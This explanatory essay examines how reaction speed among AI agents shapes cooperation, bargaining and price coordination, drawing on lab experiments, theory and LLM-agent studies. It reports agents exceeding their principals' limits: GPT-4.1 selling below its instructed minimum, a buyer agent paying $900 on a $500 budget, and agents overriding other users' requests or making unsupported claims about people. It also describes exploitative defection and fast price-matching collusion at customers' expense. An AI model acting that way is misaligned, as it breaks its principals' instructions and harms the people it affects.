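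*A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012) tested this with students at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Anonymous pairs played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds and then changed partners, more than 30 times in a session. Two players who cooperated throughout earned 10 points each. In the continuous version, players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any time, and each saw the other's switches almost at once. A second version divided the minute into eight subperiods and revealed the other player's choice only at the end of each. In the one-shot version, players learned the other's choice only at the end of the minute. The table shows how much of the time the median pair spent in mutual cooperation, once players had some experience.

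| Payoff for exploiting / for mutual defection | Continuous | Eight subperiods | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 / 4 | 93.1% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 / 4 | 89.0% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 / 8 | 90.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 / 8 | 81.1% | 0% | 0% |
| All games | 89.3% | 25% | 0% |

Payoffs strongly affected cooperation in games with eight subperiods but had very little effect in continuous play, where players could react immediately. Even the harshest version of the continuous game produced more cooperation than the mildest version with eight subperiods.

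The median player responded to a defection within 0.62 seconds, so cheating earned almost nothing. Players usually began cooperating within the first few seconds and continued until about three seconds before the end. Some defected briefly in the middle of a game, apparently to check whether the other player was paying attention. When a player broke off cooperation with more than 10 seconds left, the pair returned to cooperating in 85% of cases.

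In further sessions, Friedman and Oprea used 2, 4, 8, 15, 30 or 60 subperiods. Cooperation never became established with two or four subperiods. With more, it rose almost linearly as the reaction lag shrank, and with one-second subperiods it came close to the continuous level. A formula they had derived beforehand fitted the results well. It predicts that the median share of time spent cooperating is 1 − √2·xτ/(10 − y), where x is the payoff for exploiting, y is the payoff for mutual defection and τ is the reaction lag as a share of the whole game. For payoffs of x = 18 and y = 4, this gives 47% with eight subperiods, 72% with 15 and 93% with 60.

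Friedman and Oprea argue that cooperation didn't unravel from the end because a player who can react fast loses little by trusting the other player for too long. With the same payoffs, a player who waits to be betrayed loses at most 12τ points compared with the best possible timing, where τ is the reaction lag as a fraction of the game. That is 0.12 points out of 10 when the lag is 1% of the game, but 1.5 points with eight subperiods. A player who defects half a game too early loses nearly 3 points even when reactions are fast. People who don't care about a tenth of a point can therefore cooperate almost to the end. An AI agent that pursued every fraction of a point might not, and in strict theory it should still defect from the first second.

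In *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (2015), Bigoni, Casari and colleagues repeated the 60-second game in Bologna with different payoffs and got much the same result, a median cooperation rate of 91% among experienced players. They also varied the length of the game and let some games end at random. Over all games, including the early ones, the median was 84%. The means in the table are lower still because some players cooperated very little.

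| Average length | Fixed ending: mean cooperation | Random ending: mean cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 65.5% | 66.9% |
| 20 seconds | 63.3% | 52.3% |

In these short, fast games, people cooperated less when the ending was random than when it was fixed. Theory predicts the opposite, as experiments with slower, separate rounds had found. The threshold for δ can't explain this, because the payoffs in Bologna also give a threshold of 0.5. At that threshold, players who take a second to react can sustain cooperation if they expect the game to last only about two seconds. Bigoni and colleagues think that people learned more slowly when games ended at random, because a good strategy could earn little in a game that happened to stop early. In the fixed 60-second games, players kept cooperating until closer to the end as they gained experience. Bigoni and colleagues report in the 2011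 version of the paper that cooperation broke down 5.8 seconds before the end in the first eight games and 3.4 seconds before it in the last seven.

The economist Robin Hanson discussed Friedman and Oprea's results on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He wrote that people cooperate more when they expect more dealings and care more about the future. It is hard to make people live longer or become more patient, but making them interact more often can work as well and is often much easier. Hanson asked whether online firms cooperate more when they can change prices more often, which would be bad for their customers, and which quickly changeable actions would help nations cooperate. The second question is harder because a nation can't withdraw part of a dam or an army and restore it within a second. AI agents that share computing time or data access can cut each other's supply by a small amount and restore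 it a moment later.

### Language models with delayed reactions

Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026), in *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, had AI agents play a version of the continuous game. They paired copies of GPT-5-mini and, separately, copies of Claude Sonnet 4, for trials of 60 simulated seconds with payoffs of 5, 3 and 1. Each second, each agent chose whether to cooperate or defect. The choice took effect, and became visible to the other agent, after a fixed delay of between 0 and 20 seconds. The agents sent each other no messages, so the delay affected how soon each could see and answer the other's moves. The agents knew about the delay, and their only instruction was to maximise their own reward.

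Nishimoto and colleagues ran ten trials for each delay and looked at the last 20 seconds of each. With both models, mutual cooperation was highest without a delay, fell sharply at delays of 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20. Mutual defection hardly changed, but exploitation, in which one agent defected while the other still cooperated, rose and then fell as the delay grew.

The drop fits the theory. In a trial with a 5-second delay, one agent wrote of its partner, "They didn't retaliate against my defection, which indicates patience", and defected again. The partner's response may not have arrived yet. Nobody had suggested to the agents that they could exploit the delay.

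The recovery is more surprising. The formula that fitted the students' behaviour predicts a steady decline for these payoffs, from about 71% cooperation at a 5-second delay to none at 20 seconds. Nishimoto and colleagues attribute the difference to how the agents retaliated. The agents mostly copied each other's last move but soon returned to cooperation. At moderate delays, one defection set off a chain of others. At long delays, each response took so long that these chains rarely developed, even though the temptation to cheat was greater. A simple simulated player that usually copies its opponent, and otherwise defects more often the longer the delay, produced the same U shape. This shows that the explanation could work, but both the copying and the effect of delay on defection were built into the simulation.

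The design of the experiment may account for part of the recovery. With a 20-second delay, a 60-second trial has room for only two successive responses, at 20 and 40 seconds, compared with 11 with a 5-second delay. The agents also saw only the strategy changes from the past 15 seconds. When retaliation took effect after a 20-second delay, the defection that provoked it was no longer visible, so an agent had little chance to connect the two. In a relationship that lasted for days, chains of retaliation would have time to develop even with long delays.

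Ten trials per delay is also a small sample, and both models are well behind today's. Nishimoto and colleagues gave every agent in this test the same personality, very agreeable, careless and anxious, and agreeable agents return to cooperation quickly. Both sides always had the same delay, so the results don't show what happens when a fast agent plays a slow one, the case where the theory predicts the most trouble. Theory, results from people and results from both models all support the fall in cooperation at moderate delays, but the recovery at long delays needs a longer test before anyone relies on it.

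### When agents punish false alarms

In all these games, each player could see exactly what the other had done. If agents have to infer cheating from a signal that also varies by chance, faster reactions can destroy cooperation. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) separates three changes that people tend to lump together: a lower interest rate, a shorter time before players can change their actions, and a shorter wait for information. All three have the same effect when players see each other's actions perfectly, but not when the information is noisy.

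Suppose two agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and can't see each other's moves. After every step they both see a signal, which is bad a quarter of the time if both cooperated and half the time if one cheated. An agent gains 2 per step by cheating. If the agents punish every bad signal, cheating raises the risk of punishment by 25 percentage points, so the punishment must lower the cheater's payoff by at least 8 to deter cheating. But honest agents also see a bad signal in a quarter of all steps, and punishing these false alarms lowers their average payoff per step from 3 to 1, which is what they would get if both always defected.

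Now suppose that each choice binds an agent for two steps, and that agents punish only if both signals are bad. Honest agents get two bad signals 1 time in 16, and cheaters get them 1 time in 4. An agent gains 4 by cheating for two steps, so the punishment has to take away about 21.3 to deter cheating. Honest agents are rarely punished, so they lose only 0.67 per step on average and keep 2.33 of their 3.

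Fast agents can't solve this problem just by deciding to wait for two signals. If the first signal is good, they know that the pair can't trigger a punishment, so either of them can cheat in the second step without being punished. Waiting works only if they can't change their moves between the two steps or can't see the first signal until the second has arrived. If they can still change their moves but receive the signals in pairs, they keep a payoff of 2 per step.

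| Signals per batch | Kept per step if only information comes in batches | Kept per step if moves are fixed for the batch too |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| 3 | 2.33 | 2.71 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 2.87 |

Batches that are too large don't deter cheating, because an agent gains more by cheating for a whole batch, and the signals in a batch are too rarely all bad. If the agents expect about 100 more steps together and fix their moves for each batch, batches of four signals still work. Batches of five would need a punishment of 330, but the cooperation the agents could lose is worth less than 200. Cooperation is therefore easiest at an intermediate speed.

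In 2007, Sannikov and Skrzypacz proved in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* that cooperation can disappear entirely when noise flows in continuously. In their model, two firms see a fluctuating market price but not each other's output. As the firms react more often, each decision rests on a shorter stretch of prices, which contains mostly noise. Suppose cheating lowers a full day's reading by one standard deviation. It then lowers a reading for a hundredth of a day by only a tenth of that reading's standard deviation. Suppose also that the firms punish any reading below a threshold, and that 2.3% of readings fall below it by chance. They would catch a cheat in 16% of daily readings but only 2.9% of the short ones. If each firm earns 3 a day when both cooperate, 1 when both cheat, and 5 when it alone cheats, daily readings would leave honest firms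 2.67 a day after mistaken punishments. With the short readings, mistaken punishments would take away 7.6 a day, far more than the 2 a day that cooperation adds. A stricter threshold would trigger fewer mistaken punishments, but it would also catch so few cheats that no available punishment would be large enough to deter them.

Sannikov and Skrzypacz's result holds even if the price over a longer period makes it obvious whether the firms are cooperating, and even if the firms can pay each other compensation. But it depends on a signal that reflects only their total output, so neither can tell who cheated, and that changes without sudden jumps. Pearce and colleagues had studied signals that arrive as sudden events. Some cooperation can survive fast reactions if cheating makes bad events more frequent, such as a customer reporting a breach, but not if it only makes good events rarer, because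 a short interval without good news is normal.

### How people handle noisy signals

Laboratory evidence for this theory is much weaker than the evidence that speed helps when actions are visible. In *Frequency of Interaction, Communication and Collusion*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2019) had pairs of students act as two firms that saw only a noisy price. One firm's cheating changed the price by one unit, and noise changed it by at least that much 44% of the time. Players could change their output every period, every second period or every third. In theory, the payoffs allowed cooperation to last only when players could change output every second period.

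Without communication, players cooperated about a quarter of the time at all three speeds. When pairs could chat for two minutes before the game, cooperation rose to 70%, 74% and 66%. The first spell of cooperation lasted an average of 5.9 periods at the intermediate speed, compared with 2.9 at the fastest and 3.1 at the slowest, which matches the predicted pattern. Still, speed changed the cooperation rate by only a few percentage points, while chat nearly tripled it. Some pairs used the chat to solve the problem the theory describes. At the fastest speed, 18.5% of chats included a request or promise not to punish a single low price, compared with 4.8% at the slowest.

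A second experiment contradicts part of the theory. In Evdokimov and Rahman (2014), *Cooperative Institutions*, students played a prisoner's dilemma in steps of 0.15 seconds, with the same signals as in the example above (bad a quarter or half of the time). Some saw each signal immediately, and others received them in batches of 100, every 15 seconds. Batching the signals reduced cooperation by about 10 percentage points, from a base of 56%, even though in theory it lets a pair earn more than 29 of a possible 30 points per step between them, compared with at most 20 when they see every signal immediately. Letting players announce their plans raised cooperation by 11 percentage points, and slowing the game to one step per second made no significant difference.

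One reason may be that people can't react to a signal every 0.15 seconds, so they were already judging several at a time, and the delay mainly deprived them of feedback. Software can react to every signal, which brings it closer to the players in the theory. But those players also reason perfectly about what each signal implies, whereas language models may be as forgiving as the students were. None of these experiments tested AI agents with noisy signals.

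Whether quick retaliation supports or undermines cooperation between agents depends mainly on how clearly they can see each other's actions. Suppose two agents have agreed to limit their use of a shared server. If the server logs which agent made each request, each agent can spot a breach within seconds and respond, so cheating gains almost nothing. If the agents can judge only by how slowly the server responds, other users' traffic will often look like a breach. An agent that checked the server every second, got a false alarm in a quarter of its checks and retaliated each time would wrongly punish its partner 900 times an hour, and the partner might mistake each punishment for a new breach.

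High throughput can help here even where fast reactions do harm, because the agents could exchange complete request logs instead of guessing from response times. A cheating agent could falsify its log, though, so the record should come from the server or another party that both principals trust. Where no such record exists, the theory favours reviewing the readings at fixed intervals and keeping each agent's quota unchanged in between, even if both agents could respond much sooner.

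## Bargaining when offers take seconds

Server logs can help two agents keep an agreement about who may use a machine, but the agents must first agree on each one's quota. Bargaining takes time partly because each side hopes the other will concede. Economists have worked out in some detail how much of that time depends on the minimum time between offers.

### Taking turns to make offers

Ariel Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982) introduced the standard model, in which two players take turns proposing how to divide something until one accepts. Suppose the seller who would accept as little as $80 and the buyer who would pay up to $100 know each other's limits. They have a gain of $20 to divide, and each wait for a new offer shrinks it to a fraction δ of what it was.

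Let x be the proposer's share. A player who refuses an offer becomes the next proposer and gets x then, which is worth δx now. The proposer therefore offers δx, the other player accepts, and the proposer keeps 1 − δx. So x = 1 − δx, which gives x = 1/(1 + δ). The table assumes that the gain shrinks by 10% a day, as it might with a load of ripe fruit.

| Time between offers | δ | First proposer's share | Price if the seller opens | Gain left after 40 refusals |
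|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.9 | 52.6% | $90.53 | 1.5% |
| 2.3 hours | 0.99 | 50.25% | $90.05 | 66.9% |
| 14 minutes | 0.999 | 50.03% | $90.01 | 96.1% |
| 20 seconds | 0.99998 | 50.00% | $90.00 | 99.9% |

Faster offers nearly eliminate the advantage of going first. They also make haggling quicker, but players in this model never haggle because both can work out the result in advance.

Differences in patience still affect the split, however fast the offers come. If delay costs the buyer 10% a day and the seller only 5%, the seller gets two thirds of the gain. Differences in reply time matter even more. Suppose delay costs both sides 10% a day, but the seller's agent answers in 20 seconds while the buyer takes a day. A refusal by the seller then delays the deal by 20 seconds, and a refusal by the buyer delays it by a day, so in theory the seller gets all but half a cent of the $20. Real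 buyers wouldn't accept that, since people often reject very unequal offers even when they lose money by doing so. But a slow negotiator still has a reason to get an agent once the other side has one.

### A seller competing with its own next offer

Rubinstein's players agree at once because they know each other's limits. Suppose instead that the buyer knows the seller's cost is $50, but the seller knows only that the buyer's limit is $100 with 30% probability and $60 otherwise. If the seller could name one price and stick to it, it would ask for $100 and earn $15 on average, compared with $10 for asking $60.

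If the seller can make another offer, though, a refusal at $100 suggests that the buyer's limit is $60, and the seller will want to cut the price. A buyer with a limit of $100 can anticipate this. Waiting once more to buy at $60 would be worth 40δ to that buyer, who will therefore pay at most 100 − 40δ now. That is $64 when δ is 0.9 and $60.04 when δ is 0.999. The seller's average earnings fall to $10.50 in the first case and to barely more than $10 in the second.

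Ronald Coase conjectured in 1972 that a seller who can keep lowering its price would lose all power over it. Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson proved this in *Foundations of Dynamic Monopoly and the Coase Conjecture* (1986) for the case where every possible buyer values the item at more than it costs the seller. As the time between offers shrinks, the opening price falls to the lowest value that any possible buyer places on the item, and the sale goes through almost immediately. Faster offers help the buyer but hurt the seller, who would do better with an agent that can't lower its price.

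### Waiting as proof

The result changes if the buyer can also make offers and choose when to make them. A buyer with a limit of $60 can't prove it by saying so, because a buyer with a limit of $100 would say the same. Admati and Perry showed in *Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (1987) that the buyer can prove it by waiting, since a buyer with a higher limit has more to gain from a deal and so loses more from delay.

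In a simplified version with the same seller, the two sides split the difference once the seller knows the buyer's limit. The price is $75 if the limit is $100 and $55 if it is the lower one. A buyer with a limit of $100 gains $25 by settling at once, or $45 by pretending to have the lower limit, but only after a wait. At a discount rate of 10% a day, $45 in 5.9 days is worth $25 today, so a buyer who stays silent that long must have the lower limit. The wait reduces the gain from the deal by 44%.

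A faster channel doesn't shorten this wait, because a bargainer loses nothing by delaying a few seconds, and so the delay isn't proof of anything. The wait gets shorter only if bargainers lose more by delaying. For example, if another customer were likely to take the item within about an hour, 35 minutes of silence would be enough.

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) identifies another kind of delay that faster offers can't remove. In its model, each side has a small chance of being stubborn, meaning that it demands a fixed amount and never gives way. Ordinary bargainers can profit by pretending to be stubborn, so both sides hold out.

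Suppose each side demands $12 of the $20. Giving in yields $8 immediately. If a deal loses 10% of its value each day, holding out costs 80 cents a day, but it wins an extra $4 if the other side gives in. Holding out therefore breaks even when the other side has a 20% chance of giving in each day. Both sides face the same tradeoff, so one of them gives in after 2.5 days on average, and the delay destroys about $4 of the $20. Abreu and Gul proved that when offers become very frequent, bargaining follows this pattern regardless of the rules about who proposes when. Two agents that take 20 seconds per message could exchange more than 10,000 messages in those 2.5 days without settling any sooner.

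AI agents may make this problem worse. A principal can create a truly stubborn bargainer by telling an agent never to accept less than $92 and then becoming unreachable. The other side can't tell that instruction from a bluff unless it can inspect the agent.

### Deals that no procedure can save

In these models the two sides usually reach a deal in the end. But Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that, under some conditions, no procedure can complete every worthwhile deal unless an outsider pays for it. Their theorem applies when each side's limit is private, the possible limits overlap so that neither side can be sure a deal exists, and both are free to walk away.

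It is difficult to give both sides a reason to report their limits honestly. A buyer who understates a limit of $100 may get a lower price. The procedure could remove this temptation by charging the buyer only the seller's minimum of $80, whatever limit the buyer reports. By the same reasoning, it would have to pay the seller the buyer's limit of $100, and someone else would have to supply the missing $20.

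More conversation can't get around this. A negotiation of any length could be replaced by a neutral program that asks each side for its limit and then announces the outcome the negotiation would have reached. If a side gains by lying to the program, it would also gain by bluffing in the negotiation. The proof is about what any such program could achieve, so it covers exchanges of a million messages as well as single offers.

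Suppose the seller's minimum price and the buyer's maximum price can each lie anywhere between $0 and $100, with every value equally likely. The best possible procedure then completes a deal only if the buyer's maximum exceeds the seller's minimum by at least $25. It loses 44% of the worthwhile deals but only 16% of the total gains, because the lost deals are the ones with the smallest gains. If everyone knew that the seller's minimum was below $85 and the buyer's maximum was above $85, a fixed price of $85 would always work. Anything that credibly narrows the range of possible limits can therefore save deals.

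### Why costly fights happen

When states fail to reach a bargain, they can end up at war. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that this is puzzling, because both sides lose something in a war that a settlement would save. Suppose countries A and B dispute land worth 100. A has a 60% chance of winning it in a war, and the war would do 10 worth of damage to each side. A can expect 50 from fighting and B can expect 30, so both would prefer any settlement that gives A between 50 and 70.

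One of Fearon's explanations for war is private information combined with a motive to bluff. If B thinks that A has only a 35% chance of winning, B expects 55 from a war and won't concede more than 45, which is less than A can get by fighting. A could tell B its real chances, but a weaker A would make the same claim. Faster communication helps correct honest mistakes, such as B misreading which troops have moved, but it doesn't make A's claims about its strength more believable.

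His second explanation is the commitment problem. Suppose that A's chance of winning will rise to 90% next year. A will then accept no less than 80, which leaves B with at most 20. If a year's use of the land is worth 5, A could hand over all of it for this year and B would still get only about 24 in total. B can expect 30 from fighting now. A would gladly promise to stay modest, but B knows that A will have no reason to keep that promise. (Fearon also puts the advantage of striking first under this heading.)

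Faster exchange can make some promises unnecessary, although faster messages don't make promises binding. If two agents split a $10,000 purchase of computing time into 10,000 instalments, each paid as the service arrives, neither can steal more than about a dollar before the other stops. People would find that many instalments too tedious. A single shipment or a shift in military power is harder to divide this way.

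Fearon's remaining explanation is that the parties may be fighting over something they can't divide. He doubted that this causes many wars, since states can usually add payments or link one issue to another. Fast agents should find dividing things even easier. Two agents that each need a whole server can take turns every few seconds, which would be useless to two human teams. Speed therefore helps most with indivisible stakes, the cause Fearon considered least important.

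### Evidence the other side can check

High throughput could do more to reduce private information if agents used it to send evidence instead of claims. A buyer can easily ignore a seller's claim that costs have risen to $95, but two years of invoices signed by the suppliers are harder to ignore. A person would need days to go through the invoices, while an agent can read them in seconds.

Evidence of this kind can also lead people to reveal information they would rather keep private, as Grossman and Milgrom each showed in 1981. If sellers can prove their costs, those with the highest costs will do so. The buyer then infers that anyone who stays silent has lower costs, so the sellers with the next-highest costs reveal theirs too, and so on down to the sellers with the lowest costs. This works only if the buyer knows the seller has proof and the proof is hard to forge.

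Some facts are not recorded anywhere. An invoice shows what an item cost, but no document shows how badly its owner needs the money, or how much pain a government would accept to keep a province. Other facts lose their value when a party reveals them. Fearon pointed out that a state may hide its strengths because a rival who knew about them could prepare against them. A neutral program could help by reading both sides' records and reporting only whether a deal is possible, if both sides trust whoever runs it.

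### Cheaper deals, and more of them

Most deals that fail to happen are never negotiated, because arranging them would cost more than they are worth. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), argue that agents could change this. They build on another idea of Coase's, from 1937, that the cost of using markets explains much about how people organise firms. These transaction costs include the costs of finding prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side complies, all of which agents may soon do very cheaply.

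The 40 messages in the negotiation timed earlier took people 25 hours, which would cost $2,500 at $100 an hour, so negotiating that thoroughly would not be worthwhile for a gain of $500. Agents did the same for about $7. Shahidi and colleagues expect the more important effect to come from projects that nobody would otherwise have attempted. They also think that cheap ways of asking people what they want, enforcing commitments and checking identities could make it practical to use market designs that have so far existed mainly in theory.

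They raise several objections to their own case, starting with congestion. If 200 buyers each contact three suppliers out of 200, the average supplier gets three enquiries. If every buyer's agent contacts all of them, each supplier gets 200, most of which don't lead to a deal. Suppliers then need agents to sort the enquiries, and some agents favour the first offer they receive. Sellers may also respond to agents' comparison shopping by making their prices harder to compare. Finally, each person can have a good reason to adopt an agent even if widespread adoption leaves them worse off as a group.

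An agent also has to know what its principal wants. Shahidi and colleagues contrast selling a home, where the owner cares mostly about price and speed, with buying one, where the buyer may care about commuting time, schools, the layout and dozens of other things. An agent's small errors about each of these preferences can add up to a bad choice.

Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, found a further problem when they tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba on everyday tasks. In these tasks, simulated users shared something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four settings, groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people, and some teams stalled as they grew. For the food orders, making agents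 check their messages before ordering fixed more failures than simply letting them try again. So some of these agents had a fast channel but acted before checking it. The study did not compare agents with people, who may do no better when they organise a group dinner themselves.

### Agents trading for real people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents on deals small enough that people might not bother with them. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than 10 minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each person's agent then got a $100 budget and traded with the others on Slack for a week. The agents negotiated in ordinary language, without a fixed procedure, and didn't consult anyone before closing a deal.

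The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each on average. Participants rated the deals as fair on the whole, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. But the participants were employees of an AI company who had volunteered for the experiment, so they were likely to view it more favorably than most people would. Agents did all the trading in every version of the market, so nobody knows how many of the deals participants would have made on their own.

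Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and participants exchanged the goods from one run. In two of the others, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

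The people with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant an even deal, and people with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a gap that chance could easily produce. People who told their agents to bargain aggressively had also asked for more to begin with, and once Anthropic accounted for that, the instructions had no significant effect on prices.

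One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. It had inferred his taste accurately but had no information about what he owned.

That kind of ignorance was the main reason the book market fell short in Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel published in September. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for them. The agents traded well but knew too little about their principals. Each participant also ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with the person's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

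Anthropic considers 61% surprisingly good for such a short conversation. Someone who talked without a pause for five minutes would say about 750 words, and an agent could repeat all of them to a counterpart in well under a minute. In this market, communication was slow between people and their own agents, and faster links between the agents would not have sped it up. Longer interviews might help, and so might access to a person's past purchases, though that access would reduce the person's privacy.

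Anthropic also re-ran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in Project Deal, the model affected an agent's results more than its instructions did.

### Thousands of simulated negotiations

Negotiations involving AI agents cost so little to run that researchers can stage far more of them than they could with people. *PieArena* (2026) covers 167 negotiation sessions between people at a business school and more than 25,000 involving AI agents. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues ran more than 180,000 negotiations between agents whose instructions came from participants in a competition.

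*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that most closely matches the theory. Each of five models from 2025 played both buyer and seller against all five, over the same 600 items, making 15,000 negotiations in total. Neither side knew the other's limit, and in a third of cases no worthwhile deal existed. The agents had up to ten rounds and sent binding offers separately from their messages, so it was always clear what they had agreed to.

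When a worthwhile deal existed, the models reached one 86% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and its role. Bergemann and colleagues cite Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem as background for the missed deals, though simple mistakes could also explain some of them.

The agents divided the gains quite differently from Rubinstein's players. Waiting used up one of their ten rounds but had no other penalty, so going first should have brought little advantage if they had known each other's limits. Yet sellers, who always named the first price, took about 63% of the gain on average across the five models. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at three times its minimum price and took 77%, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. This advantage comes from the opening price rather than the buyer's impatience, so faster offers probably won't remove it.

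Buyers didn't behave as the Coase conjecture assumes, either. As a seller, o3 usually cut its opening price a lot, so a buyer that expected this could have waited. Gemini 2.5 Flash instead conceded quickly and kept only 12% of the gain when buying from o3, while o3 kept 32% when buying from a copy of itself. Across all opponents, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the buyer that finished negotiating soonest, after 5.7 rounds on average, and it had the smallest share of the gain (24%) and the lowest deal rate (86%). The ten-round limit also makes this a poor test of the Coase conjecture, because a seller can credibly refuse to cut the price after the last round.

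Some agents accepted deals they should have refused. When no worthwhile deal existed, GPT-4.1 sold below its minimum in 11.5% of negotiations with o3, despite explicit instructions not to. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that a buyer's agent with a $500 budget for an iPhone agreed to pay $900. A human negotiator going over budget usually has time to ask first or reconsider, but an agent can commit its principal within seconds unless the rules include a cooling-off period. The article also reports that buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than buyers whose agents matched the seller's, a much smaller gap than the one in Project Deal.

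All five models in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament are much less capable than today's, and newer models may keep to their limits better. None of these studies tested the theory directly by varying how quickly the agents could make offers.

### A town where prices stayed put

An agent that can change a price in a second may not do so. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 agents in a simulation of Lakeside, a tourist district of Pokhara in Nepal. The agents worked shifts, bought food and paid one another. Some owned businesses and could set prices and wages at any time.

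Regmi and colleagues compared two-week runs with few tourists to runs with 12 times as many. In the busy runs, business revenue was 4.6 times as high and 50% more businesses made a sale. Total wages rose by only 3%, which could be chance, and the share of revenue that went to wages fell from 90% to 20%. The agents changed the price of about 0.3% of the 3,981 items on sale, whether tourists were scarce or plentiful. In an ordinary market, owners facing such a rush would raise prices and bid up wages to get more staff.

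Economists often explain slow-moving prices by the cost of changing them, such as printing new menus or annoying regular customers. Printing costs can't be the reason in this simulated town. The agents seldom tried to change prices, using the price-setting tool about 18 times in a run with some 28,000 actions. They also spent little. Regmi and colleagues gave 20 agents 5,000 rupees each, and the agents still held 97% of the money when the run ended after nearly 13 simulated days.

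Regmi and colleagues warn that their design partly caused the result, because they made the menus sticky and haven't separated the effect of that from the agents' passivity. Most runs also used one mid-sized open model, Qwen3.8-27B, and in a matched comparison, switching to another model changed every outcome, including how much money the typical agent ended up with. Prices might move in a town run by stronger models, or by agents whose owners tell them to watch demand. Regmi and colleagues suggest reminding business owners that they can raise wages when a shift sells out, but have not yet tried it.

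## Fast coordination at the expense of outsiders

The business owners in simulated Lakeside rarely changed their prices. Sellers that watch their rivals and respond at once can be worse for customers than owners like these. When two shops compete, cooperation means keeping prices high, and quick retaliation against price cuts supports that cooperation, as in any repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose two shops buy the same lamp wholesale for $10. Every week, 1,000 customers buy one from whichever shop is cheaper, and they split evenly if the prices are equal. While both shops charge $15, each earns $2,500 a week. A shop that cuts its price to $14.90 wins every customer and earns $4,900 a week until its rival matches the new price. After that, each shop earns $2,450 a week, $50 less than before the cut.

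| Time until the rival matches | Extra profit from undercutting | Time at the matched price that wipes it out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | $2,400 | 48 weeks |
| 1 day | $343 | 48 days |
| 1 hour | $14.29 | 2 days |
| 90 seconds | 36 cents | 72 minutes |
| 1 second | 0.4 cents | 48 seconds |

When a rival reprices weekly, a shop that undercuts it profits for a week, and it takes almost a year at the matched price to lose that gain. The gain shrinks to less than half a cent if the rival matches the cut within a second. Neither shop has to threaten a price war, because the prospect of being matched is enough to deter undercutting. Customers pay up to $5,000 a week more than they would if competition pushed the price down to cost.

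Fast repricing is cheap. In a letter to the UK's competition authority, the economists MacKay and Brown cited a repricing service that charged $249 a month to respond to competitors within 90 seconds, or $79 a month to respond hourly.

### Negotiating through a fare database

US airlines used a computer system to coordinate prices long before language models existed. In 1992 the government sued eight of them and the Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATP), which they owned. ATP collected the fares of nearly every US airline and sent them to the airlines and to travel agents' booking systems. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994) gives the government's account of how the airlines used this system.

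An airline could attach a "first ticket date" to a fare, the day it would go on sale. An airline that wanted higher fares filed them with a future date. Nobody could buy at those fares yet, so the airline lost no sales by proposing them. Rivals that agreed filed the same fares with the same date, and the others filed counterproposals. If the date approached without a deal, the airlines postponed it, sometimes for weeks. They also used footnote codes to show which fares belonged to one package.

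In April 1989, American offered a discount on a few daily flights between Dallas and Chicago, and Delta extended the discount to all of its flights on the route. American matched Delta, but set the fares to expire only days later. It also filed the same low fares between Dallas and Atlanta, two of Delta's hubs, under the same footnote code. A Delta employee called this "obvious retaliation". Delta limited its discount to two flights, American withdrew the Atlanta fares, and some travellers between Dallas and Chicago paid up to $138 more for a round trip.

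Fares were noisy signals because they changed constantly across thousands of routes. An airline could easily have mistaken a rival's punishment for a new round of cheating and punished it in turn. The codes solved this problem by linking the Atlanta fares to the Chicago ones, which made their meaning clear.

The government counted more than 50 such agreements. An economist it hired estimated that a single one cost passengers at least $11 million in 29 of the 400 markets it affected. Investigators put the total cost to passengers at up to $1.9 billion between 1988 and 1992, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Six Airlines Settle Suit Over Fares* (1994). The airlines settled without going to trial or admitting anything, so no court tested these figures. Decades later, Air Freight News reported that government lawyers in the trial over JetBlue's plan to buy Spirit said airlines were signalling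 again by posting fare changes and quickly cancelling them.

The airlines filed changes about once a day and needed weeks to agree on a package. AI agents could exchange the same proposals, threats and concessions in minutes.

### Higher prices with no agreement at all

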